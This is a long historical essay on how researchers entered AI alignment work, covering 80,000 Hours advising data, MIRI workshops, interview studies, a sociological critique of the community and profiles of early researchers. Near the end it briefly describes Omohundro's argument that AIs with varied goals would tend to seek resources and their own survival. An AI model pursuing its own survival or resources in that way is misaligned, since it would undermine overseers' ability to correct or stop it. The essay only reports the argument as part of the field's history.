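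Over half of the people who moved towards technical AI safety followed a similar path. They were in their early or mid-twenties, had studied a quantitative subject, and had come across effective altruism but were not active in it. They read 80,000 Hours' articles on AI safety, which they found more concrete about next steps than other material, and applied for advice. An adviser then discussed with them whether the work would suit them, gave them a reading list and introduced them to people in the field.

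Zac Kenton is one of the few people 80,000 Hours named. In 2016 he was doing a doctorate in theoretical physics at Queen Mary University of London and planned to stay in academic physics. He came across effective altruism in the 80,000 Hours career guide, got involved in the community and decided to switch towards AI safety. After his doctorate he worked as a data scientist at a company where some colleagues were also interested in AI safety. An adviser introduced him to safety researchers and helped him plan how to publish in machine learning. By the end of 2018 he was a postdoctoral researcher in machine learning at Oxford, based at FHI.

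If this account is right, Kenton became interested in the field through the community route. He got his mathematical training at universities, and his colleagues at the company may also have influenced him. 80,000 Hours wrote the account, so its own career guide features prominently.

The yearly totals are a poor guide to trends in recruitment. 80,000 Hours raised its bar for recommending technical AI research in 2018, and fewer people moved into it as a result. Staff also became stricter about giving a rating of 10, which they thought might have lowered that year's count by about 20%.

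80,000 Hours had changed its categories again by its November 2020 review, which reported a net gain of 11 "top plan changes" and 188 "criteria-based" ones across all causes. The review also concluded that neither 2018 nor 2019 had matched 2017, despite a higher budget. The organisation's leading explanation was that its audience had grown so fast between 2015 and 2017 that it reached many people who were ready to change their plans. If so, much of the 2017 peak came from a backlog of such people.

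### Who came for advice

80,000 Hours asked people with a change rated 10 how they had first found out about it. Some gave more than one answer.

| First heard of 80,000 Hours through | 2017 (29 people) | 2018 (22 people) |
|---|---|---|
| The effective altruism community | 10 | 8 |
| Online promotion | 6 | 3 |
| A friend's recommendation | 5 | 3 |
| Peter Singer | 3 | 3 |
| Other sources | 6 | 4 |
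| Could not remember | 5 | 4 |

Only some of these people were moving into AI safety work. LessWrong is not among the answers, though someone who followed a link from it might have chosen "the effective altruism community" or "link on another website". The question was about 80,000 Hours itself, so the answers do not show how anyone became interested in AI.

The effective altruism community ranks first partly because of whom 80,000 Hours chose to advise. In 2017 it said it mainly coached people who already had some involvement in the community. Of 274 strong applicants for advice that year, 62 came through effective altruism conferences and 132 through appeals on its website. One appeal, at the end of its article on AI risk, read "Want to work in AI safety? We can help." Anyone who responded had already heard of the problem and was probably at least half convinced.

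In September 2017, 225 people applied. Staff put 43 in the top tier and advised 41 people, chosen partly for how likely they were to enter the careers that 80,000 Hours most wanted to fill. Staff expected about 10% of those they advised to make a change rated 10 within six months, and roughly 20% within eighteen. Some of that expected success must reflect their skill at spotting people who would have made the change anyway.

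In 2018 about 3,800 people joined the 80,000 Hours waiting list, and the organisation advised 217. It picked the most promising people, which was reasonable for a service with too few advisers, but this left its records without a comparison group. If it had drawn lots among the strongest applicants, it could have separated the effect of its advice from the effect of selection by checking three years later how many people in each group were doing alignment research.

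80,000 Hours' articles may have convinced people before they were selected for advice. Of 39 people with changes rated 10 in 2018, 21 named its online research as the most significant cause and 12 named one-on-one advice. Among the 13 with changes rated 100 in 2017 and 2018, only two named the research, while five named advice and four named talking to someone in the community. These samples are tiny, but they fit 80,000 Hours' impression that almost nobody made the changes it valued most without some in-person contact.

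### MIRI's workshops and the summer fellows

MIRI's programmes were much closer to a first job. From February 2018, MIRI and CFAR ran workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists. MIRI (2018) wanted the workshops to help it hire and to increase the number of people doing alignment research generally. Participants spent about four days in a former bed-and-breakfast in Bodega Bay, California, doing reasoning exercises and discussing AI risk. MIRI paid for everything, including flights.

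The participants came largely from groups whose way of thinking MIRI thought suited the problem. MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* gives the example of functional programmers, who build software from something close to mathematical functions. Some participants may have heard the case for AI risk properly for the first time at a workshop, in which case the workshops introduced people to the subject as well as leading to jobs. Others already knew the subject well.

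MIRI (2019) reported eight workshops that year and planned ten for 2020. The 2019 workshops had about 15 participants each, or some 120 places in total. The last workshops took place in early 2020, before the pandemic.

MIRI typically drew its hires and job trials from these workshops and credited them with "a good number of new hires". Its *2018 in review* (2019) reported three new research staff since the 2017 fundraiser, and MIRI thought it would most likely reach six to eight hires by the end of 2019. Even if all eight had come from a single year's workshops, that would be about 7% of the places. The true share was probably lower, since there were workshops in 2018 too. Some of the other participants may have taken up alignment work elsewhere, and the number who did would be more useful than the number of MIRI hires.

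The workshops were also part of the job interview. In *AIRCS workshop how I failed to be recruited at MIRI*, Arthur wrote that the recruiter turned him down half a week after he attended one. The recruiter told him that the workshop had made the difference, because it confirmed an earlier guess that Arthur had too little background in AI safety. So a capable programmer could come in from outside, but one who had spent years reading about AI risk had an advantage.

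Some recruits had done more than read. Rafe Kennedy, who joined in 2019, had a degree in physics and philosophy from Oxford and had worked at a data science startup. He then researched existential risk independently at the Effective Altruism Hotel, which housed people doing such projects. A workshop did not introduce him to the subject. Ben Weinstein-Raun, who joined in 2018, had spent two years as a software engineer at the self-driving car company Cruise. His work history alone would put him on the academic route, but the same is true of the invented Marta, so work history doesn't settle which route he took.

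MIRI and CFAR also ran the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, which seems to have started in 2015, since the 2019 programme, held from 9 to 24 August, was the fifth annual one. MIRI advertised it to mathematicians and programmers "with a serious interest in making technical progress" on alignment, so it mostly trained people who were already convinced before they arrived. Participants learned some of CFAR's reasoning techniques and MIRI's view of the problem, then spent several days doing research with MIRI's staff.

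Figures on intake and outcomes are hard to find for the summer fellows, CHAI's interns and FHI's research scholars. 80,000 Hours recorded that some of its graduate students were working at CHAI. It also advised two people who were in FHI's Research Scholars Programme by the end of 2018. Carina Prunkl, who had a doctorate in the philosophy of quantum mechanics, was working on the ethics and governance of AI, and Cassidy, a former doctor, was working on biological risks. Neither was doing alignment research in the sense used here, so anyone using a full list of FHI's scholars to count alignment recruits would first need to sort it by subject.

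### Three organisations and one recruit

Tomasz is an invented physics student. In 2016 he hears about AI risk at a student group that the Centre for Effective Altruism supports. A year later an adviser at 80,000 Hours persuades him to learn to program properly and tells him to contact MIRI. In 2018 MIRI invites him to a workshop and then hires him.

Suppose he would have stayed in physics if any one of the three had been missing. Sempere's *Shapley values* describes the usual measure of an organisation's effect as the value of the world with the organisation minus the value of the world without it. If we count only alignment researchers, this gives 1 − 0 = 1 for 80,000 Hours, for the Centre for Effective Altruism and for MIRI. Each organisation can therefore claim one researcher in its annual report, although the field has gained only one in total.

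*The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* argues that this is not really a paradox. Each claim is correct about what would have happened without that one organisation, but it is a mistake to add the claims together.

The opposite error is also possible. If any one of the three would have been enough to bring Tomasz into the field, removing one changes nothing, so each organisation's effect is 1 − 1 = 0 and all three could honestly leave him out. 80,000 Hours knew about both problems. It gave the example of one group that spends 49 hours helping someone and another that spends one hour. If the person needed help from both, each group gets full credit, which seems too generous to the second. 80,000 Hours had considered other ways of sharing credit but had not found a better one.

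Discounting for what would have happened anyway does not reliably correct the total. If each of Tomasz's three organisations thinks there was a 20% chance that he would have come without it, each claims 0.8 of a researcher and together they claim 2.4. If each puts the chance at 80%, together they claim 0.6. Both discounts are within the range that 80,000 Hours used, so dividing published totals by a fixed number would not correct them.

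Sempere prefers the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit for what a group achieves together. It averages what each organisation adds on arrival across every order in which the organisations could have arrived. Three organisations can arrive in six orders. If Tomasz needed all three, only the last to arrive adds anything, and each is last in two of the six orders, so each gets a third of the credit. If any one would have been enough, only the first to arrive adds anything, and each again gets a third. The shares add up to one researcher in both cases, which might satisfy a donor, but they are less helpful for a history of the field because they don't distinguish a recruit who needed all three organisations from one who needed only one.

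Overlap of this kind was probably common. When 80,000 Hours surveyed its users in 2022, 59% said the Centre for Effective Altruism had also influenced their career plans. About 61% had already heard of effective altruism when they came across 80,000 Hours, while 4% had learned of it through LessWrong. The survey covered all kinds of users, and 80,000 Hours recruited many respondents through its own newsletter and podcast.

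The double counting also favours the community route. Tomasz's three organisations all belong to that route, and all have donors who want to see results. His physics department taught him most of the mathematics he uses, but it has no reason to publish a list of graduates who went into alignment research. Anyone who added up the published claims would count him three times under the community route and miss the university's part in his training.

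### Training programmes in 2026

Programmes have since become much bigger. About 2,200 people applied to the summer 2026 cohort of MATS, the research fellowship formerly called SERI MATS (MATS, 2026). It places about 120 fellows per cohort, roughly as many people as MIRI's workshops had room for in all of 2019. It has about 100 mentors for them, whereas in 2017 an 80,000 Hours adviser had to introduce people to mentors one at a time.

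Figures on where these fellows come from are still scarcer than figures on where they go. MATS has analysed where its alumni went and what they credit for getting there, but warns that any credit they give MATS is a subjective view. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers more than 600 alumni of several fellowships, but only those who listed the fellowship on LinkedIn. A LinkedIn profile would usually show a fellow's degree and previous employer, but rarely what first made them worry about AI.

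## What interview studies found

In the early 2020s Nonlinear, an organisation trying to improve AI safety research, interviewed eleven people about how they had got into the field, to help newcomers plan their careers. Much of the write-up is therefore advice on things like linear algebra and choosing research questions, but it also briefly describes each person's path. These descriptions are detailed enough to show how the balance between the community and academic routes changes from one stage of entry to the next.

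### The eleven interviewees

The eleven interviewees worked in various organisations, roles and subfields, but Nonlinear did not pick them at random. *What is it like doing AI safety work*, which draws on the same interviews, repeats Nonlinear's warning about survivorship bias. Like Open Philanthropy's survey, the interviews missed people who had given up on the field. The group also leans towards Berkeley, where five had been doctoral students or interns at CHAI.

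One of the five, Vael Gates, later ran a study with much better sampling. In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of AI and its risks. Gates chose 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to two large machine learning conferences, so their selection did not depend on knowing anyone in effective altruism. But few AI researchers worked on alignment, so a random sample of 92 would include few who did. This makes the method better for learning what AI researchers think of the risk than how alignment researchers entered the field.

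All eleven of Nonlinear's interviewees had studied a science or technology subject, most often computer science or mathematics. Three had dropped out of a PhD, and almost all the others had finished one or were working on one. These backgrounds may not have been typical even then. A reader who worked at Anthropic replied that a survey of the company's technical staff had found nobody with a PhD in machine learning, though the company had since hired two people who had one. The reader considered Anthropic unusual but thought its staff reflected a wider shift towards experimental work.

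All the interviewees knew at least something about effective altruism or the rationalist community, and most were active in one of them. Three said Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had been particularly important in their decision to work on AI safety, and three said the same of 80,000 Hours. The sketches identify all three people who cited the book (Alex Turner, Stephen Casper and Scott Emmons) but credit 80,000 Hours in only two cases (Emmons and Ethan Perez), so they omit at least one influence that an interviewee considered particularly important.

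Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford working between AI safety and social science, asked not to be considered an AI safety researcher. They expected to stay involved mainly by building the community.

### The paths, stage by stage

The table codes each path by the four stages of entry. C stands for the community route, A for the academic route, and B for Bostrom's book or FHI. A question mark means the answer in the sketch is mixed or missing. The training code is based on where the person got most of their technical skills. Internships count as first positions, but workshops and summer schools count as training.

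| | First exposure | Conviction | Training | First position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Wentworth | C: rationality and AI safety, in college | ?: his own interest in agency | A: data science job | C: grant from an effective altruism fund |
| Alex Turner | C: Yudkowsky's fan fiction | B: *Superintelligence* | A: PhD in AI | A: CHAI internship |
| Vael Gates | A: CHAI, during a PhD | ? | A: PhD in neuroscience | A: Stanford postdoc |
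| Justin Shovelain | C: Yudkowsky and others, on a mailing list | C: the same reading | A: computer science, maths and physics | C: Singularity Institute fellowship |
| William Saunders | C: rationalist and effective altruist writing | ? | A: master's degree, then Google | B: FHI internship |
| Ondrej Bajgar | B: Wait But Why, drawing on Bostrom | A: AI conferences | A: maths degree, then IBM | B: FHI research scholar |
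| Dan Hendrycks | ?: advice to go into AI | ? | A: computer science degree | A: Berkeley PhD |
| Ethan Perez | C: 80,000 Hours | A: a paper on AI debate | A: computer science degree | A: New York University PhD |
| Stephen Casper | C: effective altruism | B: *Superintelligence* | A: statistics and machine learning | A: CHAI internship |
| Scott Emmons | ?: the book or 80,000 Hours | ?: both | A: maths and computer science | A: Berkeley PhD |
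| Ramana Kumar | C: LessWrong | ? | A: PhD in formal verification | C: grant for work begun through MIRI |

Counting down the columns gives a different leader at different stages:

| Stage | Community | Bostrom or FHI | Academic | Mixed or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First exposure | 7 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Conviction | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Training | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| First position | 3 | 2 | 6 | 0 |

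Most of these eleven people first encountered the idea through the community, all of them learned most of their technical skills at universities or in technical jobs, and a small majority found their first position at a university. Someone could therefore credit either LessWrong or academia for a majority of them, depending on which stage they counted.

No route accounts for a majority at the conviction stage. The sketches contain the least information about this stage, although people who argue over the routes usually care about it most. Saunders and Kumar were probably convinced by the same reading that introduced them to the subject. Counting them under the community route would raise its total to three, still well short of six.

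Several other cells could change too. Perez became more interested in safety during his doctorate, particularly after reading "AI Safety via Debate", a 2018 paper proposing that AI systems argue against each other while a human judges. That influence could be credited to machine learning, because the paper came from OpenAI, or to the community, because two of the three people who wrote it, Christiano and Amodei, had earlier ties there. Casper and Perez count towards the seven for first exposure because they encountered effective altruism first, though their sketches do not show that anyone mentioned dangerous AI to them then. And if Gates is left out, as Gates more or less requested, universities supplied five of ten first positions, which is no longer a majority.

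Although every case was counted as academic training, MIRI also helped some of the researchers. Wentworth and Saunders attended its summer programme, Turner worked through the mathematics in its research guide, and Kumar went to one of its workshops. Kumar was then doing a doctorate in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that software works as intended. At the workshop he met future research collaborators. One project, with Benya Fallenstein, who later worked at MIRI, won a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Around this time DeepMind was setting up its safety team and had Kumar in mind as a possible recruit. He joined in the second round of hiring. A staff list would show that an AI company had hired a computer scientist, but not his connection to MIRI.

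### How origin stories change

According to his sketch, Kumar read LessWrong "when it was getting started in 2008", but the site opened in 2009. In 2008 Yudkowsky was still posting on Overcoming Bias. The mistake may be the interviewer's, and it is understandable because the essays later moved to LessWrong and became known there. It is otherwise harmless, but a historian using the sketch to compare the two sites would credit LessWrong with a reader who may have come from Overcoming Bias.

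Alex Turner's case is more useful because he also described his path much closer to when it happened. In Nonlinear's sketch, he reads *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* in 2016, during college. The next year, as a doctoral student, he reads *Superintelligence*, which convinces him that AI safety is a big problem. In this account his path has two steps, each involving a book, much like the invented Marta's.

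Turner gave the earlier account in a question he posted on LessWrong during the second year of his doctorate, asking how to get friends to take alignment seriously. He had found the fan fiction a year before. Then he read the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning, and after that more about alignment, including "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. By then he appreciated that alignment was a serious problem, and *Superintelligence* persuaded him that it was "basically The Problem".

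Both versions give the books in the same order and present Bostrom's as important. But the sketch leaves out everything Turner read in between, and so omits the stage when he was partly convinced. According to the early account, Yudkowsky and Bostrom both convinced him, so his cell in the table should be a question mark. Bostrom's total for conviction would then fall from two to one. In a comment on LessWrong, Turner also said that he was not a regular reader when the fan fiction drew him in, and that it might be the best way to make people want to read the Sequences, which seem opaque at first.

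The dates also conflict slightly. A year before the second year of a doctorate is more likely to be around its start than during college. A difference of a few months is too small to affect recruitment strategy, but it gives some idea of how precise such memories are. Turner was recalling events from about five years earlier, and an interviewer then condensed the account into a paragraph.

People simplify the histories of institutions in the same way. *The Misfit Prodigy*, a book chapter about Bostrom, describes how the donor James Martin came to fund FHI. After two decades the details are hazy, and Bostrom emphasises that there was no single turning point. But the institute's lore credits a university dinner at which Bostrom sat next to Martin and won him over by talking about existential risk. Researchers asked when they became convinced may also describe a single scene because that seems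 to be the kind of answer expected.

### A poll of people who already knew machine learning

Ada, a data scientist who built language software, helped organise effective altruism in Finland. In *How I failed to form views on AI safety*, she describes spending years trying to understand why her friends worried about AI and she did not. She eventually asked them what they had read before they were convinced. The most common answer was that they had always known the issue was important and had started reading for that reason.

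If they were right, their interest led to their reading, and the reading did little to create that interest. But people who have held a belief for years often forget they ever lacked it, and Ada had no record of what her friends thought at eighteen.

Ada then joined AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online reading course run from Cambridge with hundreds of participants. On the course's Slack, she found three people who had worked in machine learning before they took up AI safety, and asked what had convinced them. They had first heard of the subject from 80,000 Hours or LessWrong, but all three named *Superintelligence* as a deep influence. This matches Turner's sketch, in which people first hear of the subject through the community and are then convinced by Bostrom. Because these three had technical backgrounds, one might have expected them to find a philosopher's book less persuasive.

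A fourth person replied to Ada, and later asked in the comments why the result had left them out. They had studied computer science and a little academic AI, and had not mentioned *Superintelligence*. Ada explained that she thought they had become interested in safety before machine learning, so they did not fit her question. This was a reasonable rule, but it changed the result from three out of four to three out of three. The fourth person had read the book some years earlier and thought well of it. Ada replied that she could have counted four out of four, unless they thought the book had not really influenced them. The exchange shows how easily a book someone merely liked could become part of the account of how they entered the field.

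The larger problem is that she could ask few engineers who had read *Superintelligence* without being persuaded, since they had little reason to take the course. Ada was an exception. She gave up on the book in 2019, finished it in 2021, and took AI risk less seriously afterwards, partly because of a passage on borrowing values from superintelligences that aliens might have built in other universes. She gave a reading list to a friend who did research on algorithms. He thought *Superintelligence* was "a bit nuts". He had also read Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* and thought Russell was "clearly not a madman", but he still decided not to get involved.

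When Ada, a data scientist, found "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2019, she saw a superficial list of good engineering habits. She assumed companies would adopt them anyway because they needed to, and she could not see why anyone had written a whole paper about them. Her reaction is some evidence against Steinhardt and Amodei's 2013 prediction that a plain description of the problem would be enough to win academics over, though one person's reaction does not refute it. Interviews with working alignment researchers would never have turned up a reaction like hers.

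### Ahmed and colleagues on the community's culture

Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher on technology and society, and four colleagues at Princeton studied the community that recruits people into AI safety. Their paper, "Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety", appeared in 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the internet studies journal First Monday. They examined how people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and AI formed an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, and how that community sustains itself.

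On the philosophy podcast Overthink (*AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*), Ahmed said the work began in 2022 with a look at who was receiving grants from the Future Fund, a charity funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. The group then studied the sites where the community meets and works. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls the result an ethnography, an anthropological study of a group through its everyday practices. The same colleagues also studied how people in alignment work, according to Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy. Ahmed described most of her interviewees as very earnest and said that not all of them were effective altruists.

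The paper covers four mechanisms. Career advice and web forums bring people together. 80,000 Hours lists jobs by cause, and the forums let people discuss an unusual worry without embarrassment, which Ahmed thought was among the things they wanted most. Forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive can make the work seem urgent. Researchers often post papers on the forums without peer review, and other members quickly build on them. Prize competitions offer money for work on the community's questions. Only the advice and forums are mainly for recruitment, but a newcomer could learn the field from the papers, and a prize might pay for someone's first research.

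Ahmed and colleagues open with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and takes a job building language models at a technology company, which they say approximates a very real path. Casper comes closest to this path among the eleven people in Nonlinear's sketches. He joined his university's effective altruism club, and Bostrom's book led him to switch from biology to machine learning, but he then did an internship at CHAI and a PhD instead of taking a technology job. None of the other ten sketches includes both a campus group and the book, and Shovelain was reading Yudkowsky more than a decade before *Superintelligence* came out. The imagined student represents recruitment around 2022, when the study began, better than recruitment in the 2000s.

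Ahmed also found people who entered in the opposite order, taking a first position before they had conviction. Some computer science professors used Future Fund money to buy themselves out of a semester's teaching so they could do research on AI safety. She told Justin Hendrix in another podcast, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), that they thought of it as just a grant and did not look into the beliefs behind it. Such professors may never reach conviction. A survey of the community would probably miss them, though a list of grant recipients would include them among the field's recruits.

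Ahmed's main criticism is that the community is insular. She thinks it draws selectively on other disciplines, rarely considers what the world would lose if its predictions were wrong, and diverts attention from harms that AI systems already cause. Molly Crockett, whom Ahmed described as a philosopher, asked her whether people in the field disclose their ties, as researchers funded by tobacco companies have to. Ahmed answered that she had instead seen forum users advise each other not to mention that a project was connected to effective altruism. If people also play down such ties when they describe their own careers, the community route is more common than their accounts suggest. Nonlinear's interviewees had less reason to hide these ties, since they were talking to an organisation in the same community.

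The editors of the paper's special issue, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, took the unusual step of having contributors review each other's work. They told Hendrix that several of the papers had struggled to find a publisher, and that earlier reviewers had objected to their negative tone or to generalisations about people. Metcalf defended the papers as empirical and thought computing journals discouraged criticism of their own field. He may be right, but reviewers who shared the authors' outlook were less likely to ask how many researchers had followed the imagined student's path.

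When someone posted the paper's abstract and introduction on LessWrong, one reader complained of not being able to find the main point. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, quoted the paper on the community's influence but doubted that the community was insular, since its members came from many countries and professions and had different financial interests in AI. But he defines the community much more loosely, with no fixed membership and room for almost anyone with serious worries about AI, including law professors and some biologists who never adopted the label. A group that broad will look diverse even if nearly all of the few dozen people doing alignment research in 2017 had read the same books.

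*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* largely accepts the description and proposes a code to fix the problem. Researchers would have to publish their materials and let outsiders check their claims, so that a close-knit group could not rely on trust and reputation alone. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside academia, which freed them from its baggage but perhaps lost them some of its strengths.

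A count of publications gives a very different picture from the forums. *Whose Safety?* (2026) identified 2,182 AI safety papers from 2020 to 2025, 97.1% of them at machine learning and language processing venues. Nearly three quarters were on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), attacking models to find their weaknesses, or alignment training. The catastrophic risks that dominate the field's public case were almost absent. The count covers peer-reviewed work, so it missed research that stayed on the forums, and many of the researchers it includes may never have worried about superintelligence. Ahmed and colleagues started from a community and its funding and found people with shared beliefs. The conference papers point to a much larger group, many of whom may have come to safety as an ordinary topic in machine learning.

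## Researchers who came through LessWrong and the Singularity Institute

Nonlinear's sketches usually include a sentence or less on what convinced someone that AI was dangerous. Nate Soares wrote several thousand words about what convinced him, most of them within a year of the events. He was a software engineer at Google when he came to agree with MIRI in July 2013. Nine months later he was working full-time at MIRI, and by June 2015 he was running it. Other people who came through LessWrong have written less about how they entered the field, and some entered for different reasons.

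### Soares and the danger

*On saving the world* (Soares, 2014) begins with Soares's Catholic childhood, when he noticed that many adults did not act on their beliefs. At fourteen he learned how the US government works and concluded that nobody competent was in charge. He decided to save the world by designing better institutions. He thought this would take charisma, political connections and a grasp of economics, so he took degrees in economics and computer science rather than mathematics. After work he wrote a book on reforming government and built a website to teach people to think more clearly.

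While researching the website, Soares kept finding LessWrong essays that made his points better than he had. He read the rest of the Sequences around the start of 2013. They explained side issues at length to stop readers from rejecting the main idea out of hand, a pattern he recognised from his own failures to persuade people. The main idea was that machine intelligence might improve itself very quickly, and he found he already held most of the premises. He believed that society neglects its biggest problems and that not much can hold back a strong intelligence. He had vaguely assumed that an AI would seek out good values, but as a moral relativist he gave up that assumption easily.

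He was more shaken that in nearly ten years of trying to save the world he had never thought about human extinction. He was afraid of making the same mistake twice by adopting the next big problem that came along. He also knew he was biased towards Yudkowsky, whose writing had introduced him to this problem. So he reexamined the question for months before agreeing with MIRI.

Soares turned to mathematics after he became concerned about the danger from AI, because addressing it seemed to require mathematics. In *The mechanics of my recent productivity*, he reports that he studied for just under 500 hours between 11 August and 12 December 2013 while keeping his job. He worked through seven textbooks, finishing five, and wrote summaries of two MIRI papers. He had taken only two college mathematics courses outside computer science, but he had read about the theory of programming languages for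 years and did not consider himself a beginner.

Soares calls his story "a rationalist coming-of-age story", and it reads like one. He warns that it leaves out most of his life and so looks more intense than it was. He gives one sentence to a year in which he burned out and gave up the whole idea. The count of papers on which he was primary author also changed. About a year after joining, he reported twelve papers, nine of them as primary author, but *Upcoming AMA with new MIRI executive director Nate Soares*, from mid-2015, gives a dozen, half as primary author. The two counts may cover different months. The dates and study hours, which he wrote down within weeks, are probably the most reliable part of the account.

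### Christiano and Taylor

Paul Christiano came to alignment with a background in mathematics. Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, writes in *What just happened?* (2026), part of a series looking back on the field, that Christiano had been on LessWrong since 2010 and was doing significant alignment research by 2013. In *AMA*, a 2021 question-and-answer session, Christiano recalled that an early post was a side observation from theoretical computer science that he thought might amuse LessWrong readers. He was not proud of it and was not sure it had helped him meet anyone. A year later he posted his first major attempt at a contribution to alignment. He would have expected some mentorship after that, but little was available.

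Christiano's way of working came from his degree. As an undergraduate he had tried to prove very small theorems slightly beyond what was known, and used final projects in graduate classes to get guidance from professors. He approached alignment in much the same way. Filan (2021), interviewing him for the podcast AXRP, said he had finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and then gone to OpenAI. Christiano had therefore been doing alignment research for about four years before he reached the last of the four stages of entry, a full-time job in the field. By then he had also co-written machine learning papers and work for MIRI.

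Christiano does not describe a moment of conviction like Soares's. He likes problems precise enough to prove theorems about, but he prefers work that addresses alignment more directly, even when the mathematics is less tidy. This preference suggests that the danger now matters more to him than the mathematics, but it is weak evidence of why he first posted in 2010.

Jessica Taylor's path into the field may have started in high school, when she read *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook that Stuart Russell co-wrote. On her LessWrong profile, she lists an undergraduate degree in computer science and a master's from Stanford. She accepted a full-time research position at MIRI starting in August 2015, and in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* she says she was there from 2015 to 2017.

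She mentioned this in October 2025 to Cade Metz, a New York Times reporter writing a book about the rationalists. Davis (2025), a long-time member of the community, published the transcript. Metz asked why people who had gathered around essays on rational thinking were so worried about AI. Taylor said she didn't know, and would not assume whether the interest in rational thinking or the worry about AI came first. The textbook teaches probability and rational choice as part of AI, so people in AI already knew these ideas, and people who liked the ideas could notice that AI was important. Thinking about decision theory for long enough also leads to the question of what happens if something else becomes better at it than you are.

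If that was Taylor's own path, she came to see the danger through the mathematics, and she learned some of that mathematics from a university textbook years before she joined MIRI. Her first position clearly belongs to the community route, although her first exposure might not.

Scott Garrabrant joined MIRI after a doctorate in mathematics. He was the lead author of its 2016 paper on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved yet. His co-authors included Soares and Taylor. His doctorate doesn't show whether he joined out of interest in the mathematics or concern about the dangers of AI.

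### An associate who came for the mathematics

One early research associate of the Singularity Institute, apparently Vladimir Slepnev, who worked at Google at the time, has said that he joined in the hope of doing decision theory mathematics. He found less of the mathematics he liked than he had hoped. He also received a great many emails about saving the world, and trying to follow them on top of his job became overwhelming. He left the programme later that year.

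Slepnev also says the paper on Löbian cooperation cites him for its main result. The result concerns the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Suppose the players are computer programs that can read each other's code, and each cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other will. It seems that both might wait forever for the other to go first.

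Suppose two programs can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. If P is provable, each program can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and P is true. By reading the code, the programs can therefore prove "if P is provable, then P". Löb's theorem, from 1955, states that a formal system which can prove this can also prove P. Both programs therefore find a proof of P and cooperate.

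A logician could enjoy this argument without an opinion on AI risk. Slepnev still considers such work an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy, and doubts that it has much to do with aligning the AI systems companies are building now. He did not do this work out of worry about AI, so on a strict definition he was never an alignment researcher. But MIRI counted this result as Friendly AI theory, and it is one of the better-known theorems from that early work, so he belongs on a list of early contributors.

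### From forum reader to researcher

Yudkowsky's essays mostly taught reasoning, and LessWrong opened with a temporary ban on discussing existential risk. Taylor thought this made sense as a strategy. As she described it to Metz, Yudkowsky kept meeting the same bad arguments when he talked about AI, and wanted perhaps twenty people he could discuss it with properly. If he taught people to reason first, he would not seem to be pushing his own views, and he expected good reasoners to end up agreeing with him on the important things.

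Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists Michael Vassar as the Singularity Institute's president from 2009 to 2012. During the same conversation, Vassar objected that Metz had cause and effect backwards, because people had been thinking about AI before the essays. Metz then asked whether everyone began discussing AI once the ban ended because they were already following Yudkowsky. Davis and Taylor both thought so. For these readers, the essays may have been less an introduction to AI than a way to find better people to discuss it with.

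The next step was discussing open problems in public. An undergraduate or a programmer could post a partial result on LessWrong without a degree, supervisor or journal, and people who cared about the question would criticize it. Christiano's early posts were of this kind, but he found that in 2010 or 2011 a good post did not lead to much.

That changed when MIRI began holding workshops regularly. In 2013, according to Timelines Wiki, it put less effort into public outreach and more into mathematical research. Benya Fallenstein attended four workshops and contributed to several results, including Löbian cooperation, before MIRI (2014) announced the hire. Soares was invited to the first two days of the December 2013 workshop, with the option of staying longer if it went well, which it did. He helped Fallenstein find a result about "tiling" agents, which can build successors and trust them to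 keep the same goals.

A few weeks later MIRI made Soares a research associate. A commenter on his post explained that associates were unpaid collaborators, and expected that MIRI's future hires would usually spend some time in that role first. Soares became a full-time employee on 1 April 2014, about fifteen months after he read the Sequences. *One medical expansion of MIRI*, a speech at a MIRI event, presented him and Fallenstein as the start of a Friendly AI team and invited followers to mark March 2014 on their timelines.

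Anyone could read the essays, but posting on open problems took some mathematics, and at a workshop, MIRI could see whether a person could work with its researchers. Soares wrote that he had "successfully signaled" his competence and drive to the right people. The textbook reviews he kept posting probably helped. A reader who had studied just as hard but told nobody might never have received an invitation.

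Soares later made the path easier to follow by compiling MIRI's research guide, which Alex Turner worked through a few years afterwards. MIRI also ran a summer programme from 2015, and CFAR's staff looked for promising people at their ordinary reasoning workshops, so by then there was an established route from LessWrong to a job.

### Ngo's case for the early community

Ngo's series contains perhaps the best argument that this route was decisive. He thinks the early rationalists could take simple ideas about very capable AI seriously and build on them, while academic machine learning could not. One of his examples is a paper in which Steve Omohundro argues that AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. Ngo does not think the paper contains a surprising result, and says its idea fits into a sentence. But he knows of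 no other community that could reliably produce such analyses or build on them.

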